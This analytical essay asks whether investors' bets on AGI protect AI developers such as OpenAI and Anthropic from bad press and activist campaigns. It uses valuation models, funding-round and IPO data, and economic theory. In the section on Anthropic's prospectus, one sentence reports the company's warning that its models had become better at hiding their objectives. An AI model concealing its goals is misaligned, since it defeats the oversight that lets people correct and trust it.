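# Do investors' bets on AGI shield AI developers from reputational pressure?

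## How bad press reaches a company through its investors, and who funds the AI developers

Reputational pressure is the attempt to change a company's conduct through bad press, boycotts, protest or public criticism. Campaigners have long used it against food companies, and some now want to use it against frontier developers. These are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. The campaigners' demands range from outside audits of new models to a halt in training larger ones. Part of the case for these campaigns is that a bad reputation makes a company a worse investment, and that its managers will make concessions to prevent this.

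The insulation claim is that bad press puts little pressure on AI developers through their investors. Those investors have bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or on transformative AI, which would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. An investor who expects a payoff that large has little reason to sell over a boycott or a month of bad press. AI developers should therefore be less sensitive to bad press than listed consumer companies are. Because the claim is comparative, it can be true even if AI developers sometimes give in to criticism.

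Groups that campaign against AI developers are small and have to choose their targets. If investors' bets on AGI do shield developers from reputational pressure, these groups would do more good by focusing on legislators or the developers' own engineers than by alarming shareholders. If not, groups that believe the claim are neglecting a way to put pressure on developers in a year when AI developers have sold more shares than ever before.

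### The investor channel

Suppose a group wants a developer to let outside auditors test every new model before release. It holds protests and publishes embarrassing material, and newspapers pick the story up. Investors start to care when they expect the coverage to have consequences, usually that customers will leave or that lawmakers will write stricter rules. Either would cut future profits, and investors who expect lower profits pay less for the shares. If the company is publicly traded, its share price drops. If it is private, its next attempt to raise money goes more slowly or on worse terms. This matters to managers because they own shares, pay their staff partly in shares and answer to a board that the shareholders usually elect. At some point they compare the cost of continued pressure with the cost of the audits, and they concede if the audits would cost less.

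The chain can break at any step. Newspapers may ignore the protest, or customers may complain but keep paying. The insulation claim is that the chain breaks between expected trouble and the share price. An investor can believe all the bad press, expect the developer to lose some subscribers, and still think the shares are worth as much as before.

Managers can also face pressure from staff who resign or refuse work, customers who cancel, or regulators who step in. These pressures could remain even if bets on AGI stopped investors from reacting to bad press at all.

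### Where the claim came from

The argument took shape in 2023 within effective altruism, a movement whose donors had funded much of the previous decade's campaigning for farm animals. Over about ten years, animal groups won some 3,000 new corporate policies, many of them promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and 88% of the companies whose cage-free deadline had passed had kept their promise. The proposal was to use the same approach for AI safety. A permanent organisation with paid staff would press specific companies for specific changes, starting with friendly meetings and turning to bad publicity if those failed. AI safety already had expert policy institutes and a few small protest groups, but almost nothing in between.

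A campaigner who had recently left The Humane League, one of the animal groups that run such campaigns, liked the idea but raised a difficulty. In the campaigner's experience, a company roughly compares its expected losses from resisting a campaign and from giving in, and it gives in when it expects to lose at least as much by resisting. This was an impression from the job, with no statistics behind it, and the campaigner acknowledged that people in companies sometimes simply do the right thing.

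For eggs, G is small and has a ceiling, because a food company can change suppliers within weeks or months and then pays a low-double-digit percentage more for a single ingredient. Even a middling campaign can therefore push W above G. For AI, it is hard to see a ceiling on G. Google held more than 90% of the web search market, yet the arrival of a chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's much smaller search engine, set off an internal emergency at Google. If developers are that afraid of falling slightly behind, a campaign would have to threaten enormous losses before one accepted safeguards that slowed it down. The campaigner suspected that the oil industry had ignored decades of bad press for much the same reason, because selling more oil was worth more to it than a good reputation.

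This argument is about what the company stands to lose and does not involve investors. The insulation claim adds that shareholders see the same prize as managers and so will not punish them for pursuing it through heavy criticism. That step is natural but needs its own evidence. Managers might be determined to win the race despite bad press while their investors are nervous, and then W could be larger than the managers would like.

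The reply to the difficulty was that a race raises W as well as G. If a delay of a few months is a disaster for a developer, then a campaign that can plausibly cause one poses a serious threat. The former campaigner thought this obvious in hindsight and became much less certain. Someone also suggested, drawing on boycotts by American anti-abortion activists, that companies with many products make better targets than specialists. Customers angry about a chatbot's failings can stop buying Microsoft's other products, which is harder to do to OpenAI.

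By April 2026 a blunter version of this argument had reached the business press. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* compared polling on AI with AI executives' statements. The Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the use of AI, and Gallup found that 22% of Generation Z felt excited about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless kept warning of a "serious employment crisis". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed such warnings as "fear-based marketing".

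This is thin evidence for the insulation claim, because it shows that executives had not changed their message but not what their investors thought. Axios also expected the indifference to be temporary, and said the labs might regret it once they had public shareholders and had to show revenue growth every quarter. On that reading, private ownership protects a developer at least as much as any belief about AGI does. Some of the public hostility was already costing money through opposition to data centres. In 2025, 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion were blocked or delayed, and a $6 billion project in Missouri fell through after voters removed half the city council over it. This pressure starts in local politics, but it could eventually reach investors, because a developer that cannot get computing power is a worse investment.

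### Rounds, valuations and listings

How bad press would show up in a company's finances depends on how the company sells its shares. A private company sells them in funding rounds, to investors it chooses and at an agreed price. That price implies a valuation of the whole company, and a "post-money" valuation includes the cash just raised. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The new investors received about 6.7% of the company, and the deal implied that it had been worth $900 billion before their investment. Three months earlier, its valuation had been $380 billion (Quartz, 2026). If Anthropic had raised the same $65 billion on top of that valuation, it would have given up nearly 15% of the company.

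That difference is how a bad reputation could cost a private company money. If investors think less of the company, its existing owners give up a larger share for the same cash, or the company fails to raise the full amount it sought. A private company has no daily share price that could fall between rounds, so a scandal that is forgotten before the next round may have no effect. AI developers raise money unusually often, however. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists three OpenAI rounds in eighteen months: $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025, and most recently $122 billion at $852 billion.

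Anyone can buy shares in a listed company on a stock exchange. A company lists through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, for which it must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks (in the United States, Form S-1). After that, its share price changes every trading day as investors reassess the company. A fall in the price hurts managers and staff who hold shares, and it hurts the company the next time it wants to sell new shares or pay for an acquisition with them. It doesn't take cash out of the company, which has already sold the shares being traded.

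Much of the money in AI comes from strategic investors, who also do business with the company they invest in. In OpenAI's March 2026 round, Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Together they committed nine-tenths of the total, though $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon sells OpenAI cloud computing, Nvidia sells it chips, and SoftBank is a partner in its data centres. These investors can gain from OpenAI's spending as well as from its shares, which gives them a reason to stay invested despite bad press even if they doubt that AGI is coming. So when a developer's funding holds up under criticism, a bet on AGI is only one possible explanation.

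### Who owns the developers in December 2026

OpenAI is the only large independent developer that is still private. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but kept open the option of staying private longer (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and talking of 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The date is now the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). In the meantime, OpenAI is trying to fill another private round and has reportedly secured about $11 billion of the $20 billion it hopes to raise (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

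Its two main independent rivals, xAI and Anthropic, instead went public in 2026, xAI as part of SpaceX. SpaceX acquired xAI early in the year and raised $75 billion in June. The previous record was $29.4 billion, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then took up their option on extra shares, which brought the total to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, kept 82.4% of the votes, according to Wheatley's *Elon Musk's SpaceX raises record-breaking $75B after pricing IPO at $135* (2026). Anthropic broke SpaceX's record five months later. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the public sale, nearly all of which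 went to the company, and a further $26.0 billion from seven chip and cloud companies that bought shares privately at the same price.

| Developer | Ownership | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private; IPO put off to the first half of 2027 | $122 billion committed in March 2026 at $852 billion post-money, by OpenAI's own account, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, with Microsoft and many investment funds alongside |
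| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, at an IPO price of $83 a share | $65 billion in May 2026 at $965 billion post-money, led by the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia; then public shareholders, plus AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since 12 June 2026 at an IPO price of $135 a share | SpaceX's shareholders, who paid $75 billion in the IPO ($85.7 billion with the extra shares), and SpaceX's other businesses |
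| Google | Part of Alphabet, listed since 2004 | Largely profits from advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta | Listed since 2012 | Largely profits from advertising |
| Microsoft | Listed since 1986 | Largely profits from software and cloud computing |

In 2023, someone sceptical about campaigns could assume that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were funded by private capital. That is now fully true only of OpenAI, and even its investors have become a broader group. OpenAI (2026) said that more than $3 billion of its March round came from individuals who invested through their banks, and that several exchange-traded funds, which ordinary savers can buy on the stock market, would hold its shares. The assumption never applied to Google, Meta and Microsoft. Their shareholders own large, profitable businesses that include an AI programme, and many would have bought the shares even if nobody had mentioned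 AGI.

Listing changes who can own a developer and how quickly they can sell, but it does not settle what the new owners are betting on. The first evidence from Anthropic's debut is mixed. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported that the company began trading at that value despite public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods, which looks like insulation from reputational pressure. But Faisal, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that people had at first expected $2 trillion. It is unclear from the price alone how much of the $500 billion difference, if any, was due to the reputation of Anthropic or of AI in general.

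## Theory: how a bet on AGI changes what bad press costs a company

Bad press can lower a share price only by lowering something that investors are paying for. Someone who buys shares in an AI developer pays for the business it has now and for a chance of owning a far larger one later. A simple model keeps the two apart:

value = B + p × W

B is the worth of today's business, p is the chance that the company wins a very large prize, such as building AGI before its rivals, and W is the size of that prize in today's money. (W stands for winnings here. In the earlier comparison with eggs, the same letter meant a company's losses from resisting a campaign.)

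In this illustration, a consumer brand is worth 100, all of it B, and the discount rate is 8%, so investors value $1.08 next year at $1 now. At that rate, a business worth 100 earns a steady 8 a year. A boycott that cuts the brand's cash flow by 10% for two years costs it 0.8 each year, or about 1.4 in today's money. A developer with B = 20, p = 0.10 and W = 800 is also worth 100, but only a fifth of that comes from its present customers, so the same boycott costs it about 0.3. If bad press instead lowers p from 0.10 to 0.09, the developer loses 8.

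Both companies start at 100, so the losses below are also percentages.

| What happens | Loss to the consumer brand | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow falls by 10% for two years | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Cash flow falls by 10% for good | 10 | 2 |
| The chance of winning falls from 10% to 9% | none | 8 |
| The prize arrives a year late | none | 5.9 |

Investors' bet on AGI makes a developer's value less sensitive to lost sales and more sensitive to anything that changes its odds of winning, such as new regulation, the loss of key staff or a rival pulling ahead. Investors seem to punish companies that fall behind. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) attributes a fall of more than $120 billion in Samsung's market value to fears that it was losing the AI race, although Samsung also sells phones and memory chips and its shares move for many reasons.

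The protection is weaker if a boycott also lowers p, the developer's chance of winning the race to AGI. Suppose the boycott takes 1.4% off both B and p, so that p falls from 10% to about 9.86%. The developer then loses 1.4% of its value, just as the brand does. Nobody can estimate p that precisely. An investor who dismisses a boycott is judging that it will not affect the race, and that judgement could be wrong however large the prize is.

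None of this is unique to AGI. A small biotechnology firm with one drug in trials has almost no sales to boycott, and a regulator can ruin it with a single decision. The potential payoff from AGI, however, is so large and so hard to estimate that investors can justify almost any valuation.

The model treats B and p as separate for convenience, but this is doubtful because a developer's sales pay for some of the computing power it needs to win. A boycott matters little if investors make up the lost revenue, but otherwise it also lowers p, and does so sooner if the developer is short of cash. The split of 20 and 80 is also an assumption, which can be checked against what investors pay for each dollar of actual revenue.

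Some criticism may even raise a developer's valuation. A campaigner who warns that the developer's next model could be dangerously powerful also tells investors that it could be powerful. Bad press about chatbots giving wrong answers does not have this effect.

### Three claims in one

Investors who think less of a company do not automatically change what it does. People who say that AI developers are insulated may mean any of these:

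- Investors do not react. They hear the bad news and value the shares as before.
- The company does not feel their reaction. Investors mark the shares down or stay away, but the company has enough cash or finds other buyers.
- Managers do not give in. The company feels the loss, and the people in charge decide that the concession would cost more, or simply refuse.

A bet on AGI directly affects only whether investors react to bad press. Whether their reaction hurts the company depends mostly on when it next has to sell shares and how much of its staff's pay is in shares. Whether managers give in to the pressure depends on what the company would lose by doing so and on who can remove them.

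Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. If a developer releases its next model on schedule in the middle of a scandal, its managers did not give in, but its investors may still have been alarmed. A successful funding round shows that the company found enough buyers at the price, but it is little evidence of how many others the scandal put off.

### Why private rounds favour optimists

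In the example, an investor who puts the developer's chance of winning at 10% would pay 100 for the whole company, and one who puts it at 5% would pay only 60. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that optimists set the price when pessimists cannot sell short, that is, borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Without short selling, a pessimist can only decline to buy, so the price reflects the expectations of "the most optimistic minority", as Bart and Masse summarised the argument in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (1981).

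Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, set it out as a small model. Investors' estimates of what a share will be worth spread evenly from μ − κ to μ + κ, so μ is the average estimate and κ measures how much they disagree. Because investors dislike risk, they want a discount, here called c, which grows with the riskiness of the shares and with the number they have to hold. If they can sell short, the price is μ − c and every opinion counts. If they cannot, and κ is larger than c, the price is

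μ + κ − 2√(κc)

Suppose the average estimate is 100, the discount is 10 and the estimates run from 60 to 140. The price is then 90 with short selling and 100 without it. Bad press then persuades everyone whose estimate was below 100 to cut it by 10. With short selling, the price drops by 5, because half the investors have cut their estimates by 10. Without short selling, the price stays at 100, because none of those investors owned the shares. A private developer can therefore keep its valuation even when half of its potential investors come to think worse of it.

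Private technology companies come close to meeting Miller's condition. Their shares do not trade freely, so short sellers have none to borrow (Levine, 2025, *Bet on or Against the Unicorns*). The law professor Matthew Wansley compared a private funding round to an auction in *Taming Unicorns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). A startup pitches to many venture capital firms but needs only one to say yes. If most firms think the company is a fraud, it can still raise money from "an especially credulous or risk-loving contrarian". The firms that decline cannot profit from their doubts, and they keep quiet because they want founders to like them.

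Wansley's contrasting case is Nikola, an electric truck maker that went public in 2020. The short seller Nathan Anderson then investigated the company and revealed that a truck that appeared to be speeding in a promotional video was actually rolling down a hill. Nikola's shares lost more than half their value. If Nikola had stayed private, nobody would have had the same financial reason to investigate it.

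Nikola was accused of fraud, which directly affects what a company is worth. A protest over AI safety gives a short seller much less reason to bet against a developer, unless it reveals something that investors did not know.

The auction argument also works only if one willing bidder is enough. One is enough for a startup raising $10 million, but OpenAI's March round needed $122 billion. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, selling four times as many shares raises the discount in the example from 10 to 40. The price is then 60 with or without short selling, because the company has to attract nearly every investor, including the most pessimistic. Raising more money therefore makes it harder for a developer to rely only on optimists.

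Tests on listed shares have not settled whether the effect Miller described is real. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis compared share returns with disagreement among analysts and found no support for the claim that disagreement makes shares too expensive. But Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006), in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, pointed out that Miller's argument requires both strong disagreement and obstacles to short selling, and that earlier tests had examined only one of these. Both conditions hold for private AI developers, so a weak effect among ordinary listed shares is not much evidence against a strong effect on their shares.

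Venture capitalists may have a further reason to worry less about scandal. Wansley argues that they expect most of their companies to disappoint and a few to make up for the losses, so a startup that fails in a scandal costs them no more than one that fails for lack of customers. They would still care whether a company fails, even if they don't care how. The argument also fits small early stakes better than late ones. For example, someone who bought into OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion would need it to reach about $8.5 trillion for a tenfold gain.

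Optimists may also care about bad press they think is nonsense, because most of them intend to sell one day. Scheinkman and Xiong describe a 1978 model by Michael Harrison and David Kreps in which investors pay partly for the right to resell. If they expect to meet a more enthusiastic buyer later, they will pay more than they themselves think the shares are worth. Expecting less enthusiastic buyers can likewise lower what they will pay. A fund that is certain of AGI but plans to sell soon after an IPO has to consider what pension funds and ordinary savers will think of the developer by then.

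### Investors who also sell to the developer

Strategic investors complicate the model because they can profit from more than their shares. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips, and those chips cost $5 billion to make. The chip maker has already made a $5 billion profit on the chips, so its shares in the developer can lose half their value before it loses money on the deal.

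This works only if the investment brought in sales that the chip maker would not otherwise have made. When chips are scarce, it could have sold them to another buyer for cash. In that case, the profit on the chips does not make up for a bad investment, and the chip maker has as much reason as any other investor to worry about the shares it bought.

Cloud companies are in a similar position. According to *Amoral Drift*, a substantial part of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI was probably cloud computing credits, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Such an investor could demand almost anything, but using that power to slow the developer down would mean slowing one of its own large customers.

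Several strategic investors have also backed more than one AI developer. Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has invested heavily in both. If a scandal drives customers and researchers from one to the other, these investors lose on one holding, gain on the other, and still sell computing power to both. Industry-wide rules would be much worse for them, since a limit on training large models would hurt every developer they have invested in and reduce demand for their chips. They can therefore ignore bad press about one company unless it seems likely to lead to legislation.

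### Why dependence on outside money could cut the other way

Resource dependence theory suggests that AI developers should be unusually easy to influence. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) argues that organisations respond to whoever controls the resources they need. This builds on the sociologist Richard Emerson's account of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list what makes an organisation dependent on an outsider: the organisation cannot do without the resource, the outsider can choose who gets it, and there are few other sources.

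An independent developer's need for capital meets all of these conditions. The developer cannot train a leading model without billions of dollars, investors are free to refuse, and few of them can invest that much. Google and Meta depend less on investors because advertising pays for most of their AI work. An established food company may depend on them even less, since it funds itself from sales and rarely issues new shares. On this view, independent AI developers are more exposed to reputational pressure than established companies are, contrary to the insulation claim.

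*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013), a review of the theory, notes that Pfeffer and Salancik thought social approval mattered mainly when the people giving it also controlled information or material resources. Protesters who control neither have to persuade someone who does. If investors want AGI as fast as possible, a developer that depends on their money will be more obedient to them and less responsive to everyone else.

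Dependence also causes little trouble while money is plentiful. Pfeffer and Salancik, quoted by Jaquette, argued that an organisation becomes vulnerable when a supply it relies on might no longer be assured. The theory therefore predicts that a developer will dismiss its critics in a boom and become more careful when a funding round is hard to fill.

Resource dependence theory is a good guide to whom a developer has to listen to, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer will do as they ask. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, lists several possible responses: the company can comply, create the impression that it has already complied, look for other suppliers or try to gain influence over the people making the demand. Complying encourages further demands. Nienhüser judged the theory well supported overall but complained that it does not predict when a company will choose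 one response over another. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, added that some of the classic evidence, on mergers and shared directors, compared whole industries and may reveal little about individual companies.

### Selling up or speaking out

Investors who dislike what a developer is doing can sell their shares or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and noticed that exit can undermine voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells his example of the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. Businesses with cargo to ship were the customers most likely to complain and the first to switch to trucks. Because the government subsidised the railways, managers hardly noticed the lost revenue, and they no longer faced complaints from the customers who had left.

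Investors' money could protect an AI developer from the effects of departures, as the subsidy protected the railways. If people who worry about AI safety refuse to buy a developer's shares, others will own them, and fewer shareholders will raise safety concerns. Staff can leave too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with a stated commitment to safety, which gave OpenAI a competitor but also removed some of the people most likely to object from inside. The comparison with the railways fails if investors stop funding the developer, because departures would then harm it.

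*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) turns Hirschman's distinction into a mathematical model. Each company in the model either stays dirty and harms the world or pays to become clean. Divestment and boycotts lower a dirty company's value, but the lower prices lead selfish investors and customers to buy more. If 10% of people take part, fewer than 10% of companies clean up.

A binding shareholder vote works better, provided that most shareholders care at least slightly about other people. A shareholder in the model supports the clean option if λ × (h − d) is larger than the shareholder's own loss, where λ is the weight given to other people's welfare. Suppose that becoming clean costs $8 billion (d) and prevents $20 billion of harm (h), and that shareholders give other people a weight of one in a thousand. Then λ × (h − d) is $12 million. Someone who owns a millionth of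 the company would lose $8,000 and vote for the change, while someone who owns 1% would lose $80 million and vote against it.

This theory suggests that shareholders are poorly placed to make AI developers reduce harm. Founders, staff and strategic investors hold large stakes, and *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), an earlier summary by the same economists, warns that large shareholders and managers with stock options are too reluctant to reduce harm because they bear too much of the cost. It adds that voice is not feasible when one person controls the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook, or when a company is private. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voice in the model, but neither generally achieves the best outcome.

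Broccardo and colleagues deliberately leave out of their model the damage that one company can do to the others in an investor's portfolio, an omission that matters for AI. A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market would lose heavily if an AI accident disrupted the economy, so it could want stricter safeguards for purely selfish reasons. A venture fund with most of its money in one developer would not have that incentive.

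### When giving in is the cheaper option

Campaigners can also threaten a company with a loss without appealing to its shareholders' consciences. The economist David Baron called this private politics, in which activists target a company directly instead of asking a government to regulate it. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2003, he gave the example of Greenpeace, which pressed Coca-Cola over the greenhouse gases in its refrigerators. Coca-Cola promised to phase out the gases by the 2004 Olympics.

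*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models such campaigns as a demand combined with a promised reward and a threat of harm. The company concedes if conceding, minus any reward, would cost it no more than the threatened harm. The former animal campaigner offered a similar rule of thumb in 2023, but we can now get some numbers from the valuation model.

Suppose campaigners want outside audits that would delay the developer's prize by three months. At an 8% discount rate, the delay would cost the developer about 1.5. A boycott that costs it 0.3 will not persuade it to accept the audits, but a campaign that credibly threatens to lower its odds of winning the prize from 10% to 9% should, because the expected loss is 8. If the delay would also let a rival pull ahead and lower the developer's odds by a percentage point, conceding would cost more than 9, and the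 developer should refuse.

This gives campaigners a reason to choose demands that do not slow a developer relative to its rivals. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, if each step of a concession costs the company twice as much, the activist's best demand is only a quarter as large. An audit that runs alongside the developer's own tests costs it less than one that holds up a release. A rule that every developer accepts at once costs even less, because no developer falls behind the others.

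Baron and Diermeier also explain why a company might pretend not to care. Activists prefer targets that are likely to give in, so a company can deter them by building a reputation for toughness. An AI executive who dismisses bad press may be sincere or may be trying to send campaigners elsewhere, so such statements are poor evidence that the company is shielded from reputational pressure. Baron and Diermeier assume, however, that managers weigh costs sensibly and that activists can deliver the harm they threaten, which small AI safety groups may find hard to do.

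Most of these theories focus on shareholders or outside critics. *Amoral Drift* argues that the pressure on AI developers to pursue profit comes mainly from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who have a large share in future profits and whom the company cannot replace. The title is Hart and Zingales's term for how market pressure makes companies abandon their social aims. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting ordinary shareholders' power. OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge, and Anthropic gave a trust the right to elect a majority of its directors. But both also gave shares to employees and technology companies with far more leverage than ordinary shareholders.

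The main evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit board fired Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Microsoft promised them all jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left. Employees had a lot of money at stake, because outside investors had begun to pull out of a planned purchase of employees' shares. When a sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

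That shows that staff and Microsoft could overrule the board, but not that money was the reason. Employees may also have liked Altman or feared for their work, and *Amoral Drift* concedes that it can only speculate. The argument is also about profit, not resistance to bad press. Employees who own shares will oppose an audit that delays the next model, but if a scandal threatened to drive away the company's best researchers or bring in harsh new rules, they would have a financial reason to demand that managers settle with the critics.

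## Documents and prices: what investors in AI developers are paying for

How far a bet on AGI protects a developer from bad press depends on how much of its price rests on that bet. In the valuation model, the AGI prize made up four-fifths of the developer's price. If it made up a fifth, the two-year boycott would cost the developer 1.1% of its value, close to the consumer brand's 1.4%. Nobody can observe the split directly, but developers have told investors what they were buying, the prices can be compared with revenue, and economists have looked for signs of AGI in the bond market.

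### From a donation to ordinary shares

OpenAI told its first outside investors that they were betting on AGI. In 2019, the year it set up a profit-making subsidiary, Altman said in a public interview that OpenAI had no idea how it would earn revenue. He said that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to make investors a return.

By 2023, OpenAI was warning investors on its website that they could lose everything and that the company might never make a profit. It said it would be wise to see any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Heise's *Investments are donations* pointed out that this warning went beyond the risk of the business failing.

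The warning undermines the bet if taken literally. If money stops mattering after AGI, even a huge payoff in shares is worth little, so the prize in the valuation model is small however likely AGI is. The investors who kept paying higher prices evidently did not take the warning literally.

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an early fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anyone who invested on that basis was paying mostly for the chance that Anthropic would be one of those companies.

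OpenAI's later investors wanted firmer terms. Its operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and some investors demanded the right to take their money back if the company did not restructure, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. OpenAI told the attorney general that many potential investors had turned down recent rounds because of its unusual governance. The company restructured in October 2025. All shareholders now own the same traditional stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure* page, which no longer includes the donation warning.

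OpenAI's restructuring removed a cap on investors' returns, which had been set at 100 times their money for the first backers and less for later ones. Such a cap hardly matters to someone who expects a good software company, so believers in AGI had the most to gain from removing it. The restructuring therefore shows that OpenAI's investors wanted a profit, but it doesn't show what they expected to make their money from, or that ordinary profit-seekers had replaced the believers.

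### What Anthropic warned buyers about

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told buyers that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The risk factors, which list what could go wrong for buyers, take up 69,800 of about 240,000 words, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

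Lawyers write risk factors largely to limit the company's liability. In the United States, buyers can sue if a prospectus leaves out something important, and a company is harder to accuse of hiding a danger it named in advance. A company loses almost nothing by adding another warning. Long lists are therefore common, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A risk factor shows that lawyers thought a danger worth disclosing, but not how probable the danger is or what it would likely cost.

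One of Anthropic's warnings to investors concerns its dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Anthropic said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. So the company thinks a bad reputation could reduce its sales. But this bad publicity came with a government sanction, which a campaign group cannot impose.

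Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that its policy positions and its executives' statements had attracted "criticism from influential political figures", and that it might face "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic did not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei online in September as a "perfect little angel". Nolan counts Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out. A political backlash could lead to investigations and worse treatment in government contracts. It could also lead to immigration action against staff, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*.

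Several risks, such as losing foreign researchers or facing rules that rivals escape, would hurt Anthropic's chances in the AGI race, and investors' bets on AGI give it little protection against them. This offers campaigners little comfort, because these critics object to Anthropic's stance on AI safety. Shareholders who wanted the criticism to stop might ask Amodei to talk less about danger. Anthropic told buyers that it expected to continue its political advocacy.

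Investors were also thinking about public hostility before the IPO. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's finance chief was taking questions from potential investors and that the prospectus would describe public antipathy to AI and its data centres as a "key risk factor".

Anthropic's most unusual warnings are about catastrophe. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its own models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a serious AI accident. Nolan called the risk factors perhaps the wildest ever published by a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they were too mild. He argued that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly,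 played down how much it would sacrifice for safety, and tried to sound as normal as possible. They can both be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but restrained for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Warning investors about extinction may also hurt a company's valuation less than one might expect. Extinction would wipe out Coca-Cola's shareholders as well as Anthropic's, so the risk gives investors no reason to sell one and buy the other. But if a model caused a smaller disaster, with tens of billions of dollars in damage, its developer would face the lawsuits, and given the warning about insurance, shareholders might have to bear much of the cost.

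The warnings did not prevent a successful sale. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company sold 980 million at $83, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). This is what we would expect if the insulation claim were true. But investors had known about the Pentagon dispute since February and about Amodei's fears for years, so any discount for them was probably in the price before the company put the warnings in writing.

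### How many years of revenue?

A common way to compare companies is to divide their value by their annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, so at a valuation of $1.5 trillion investors paid about 22 times annualised revenue (1,500 ÷ 68).

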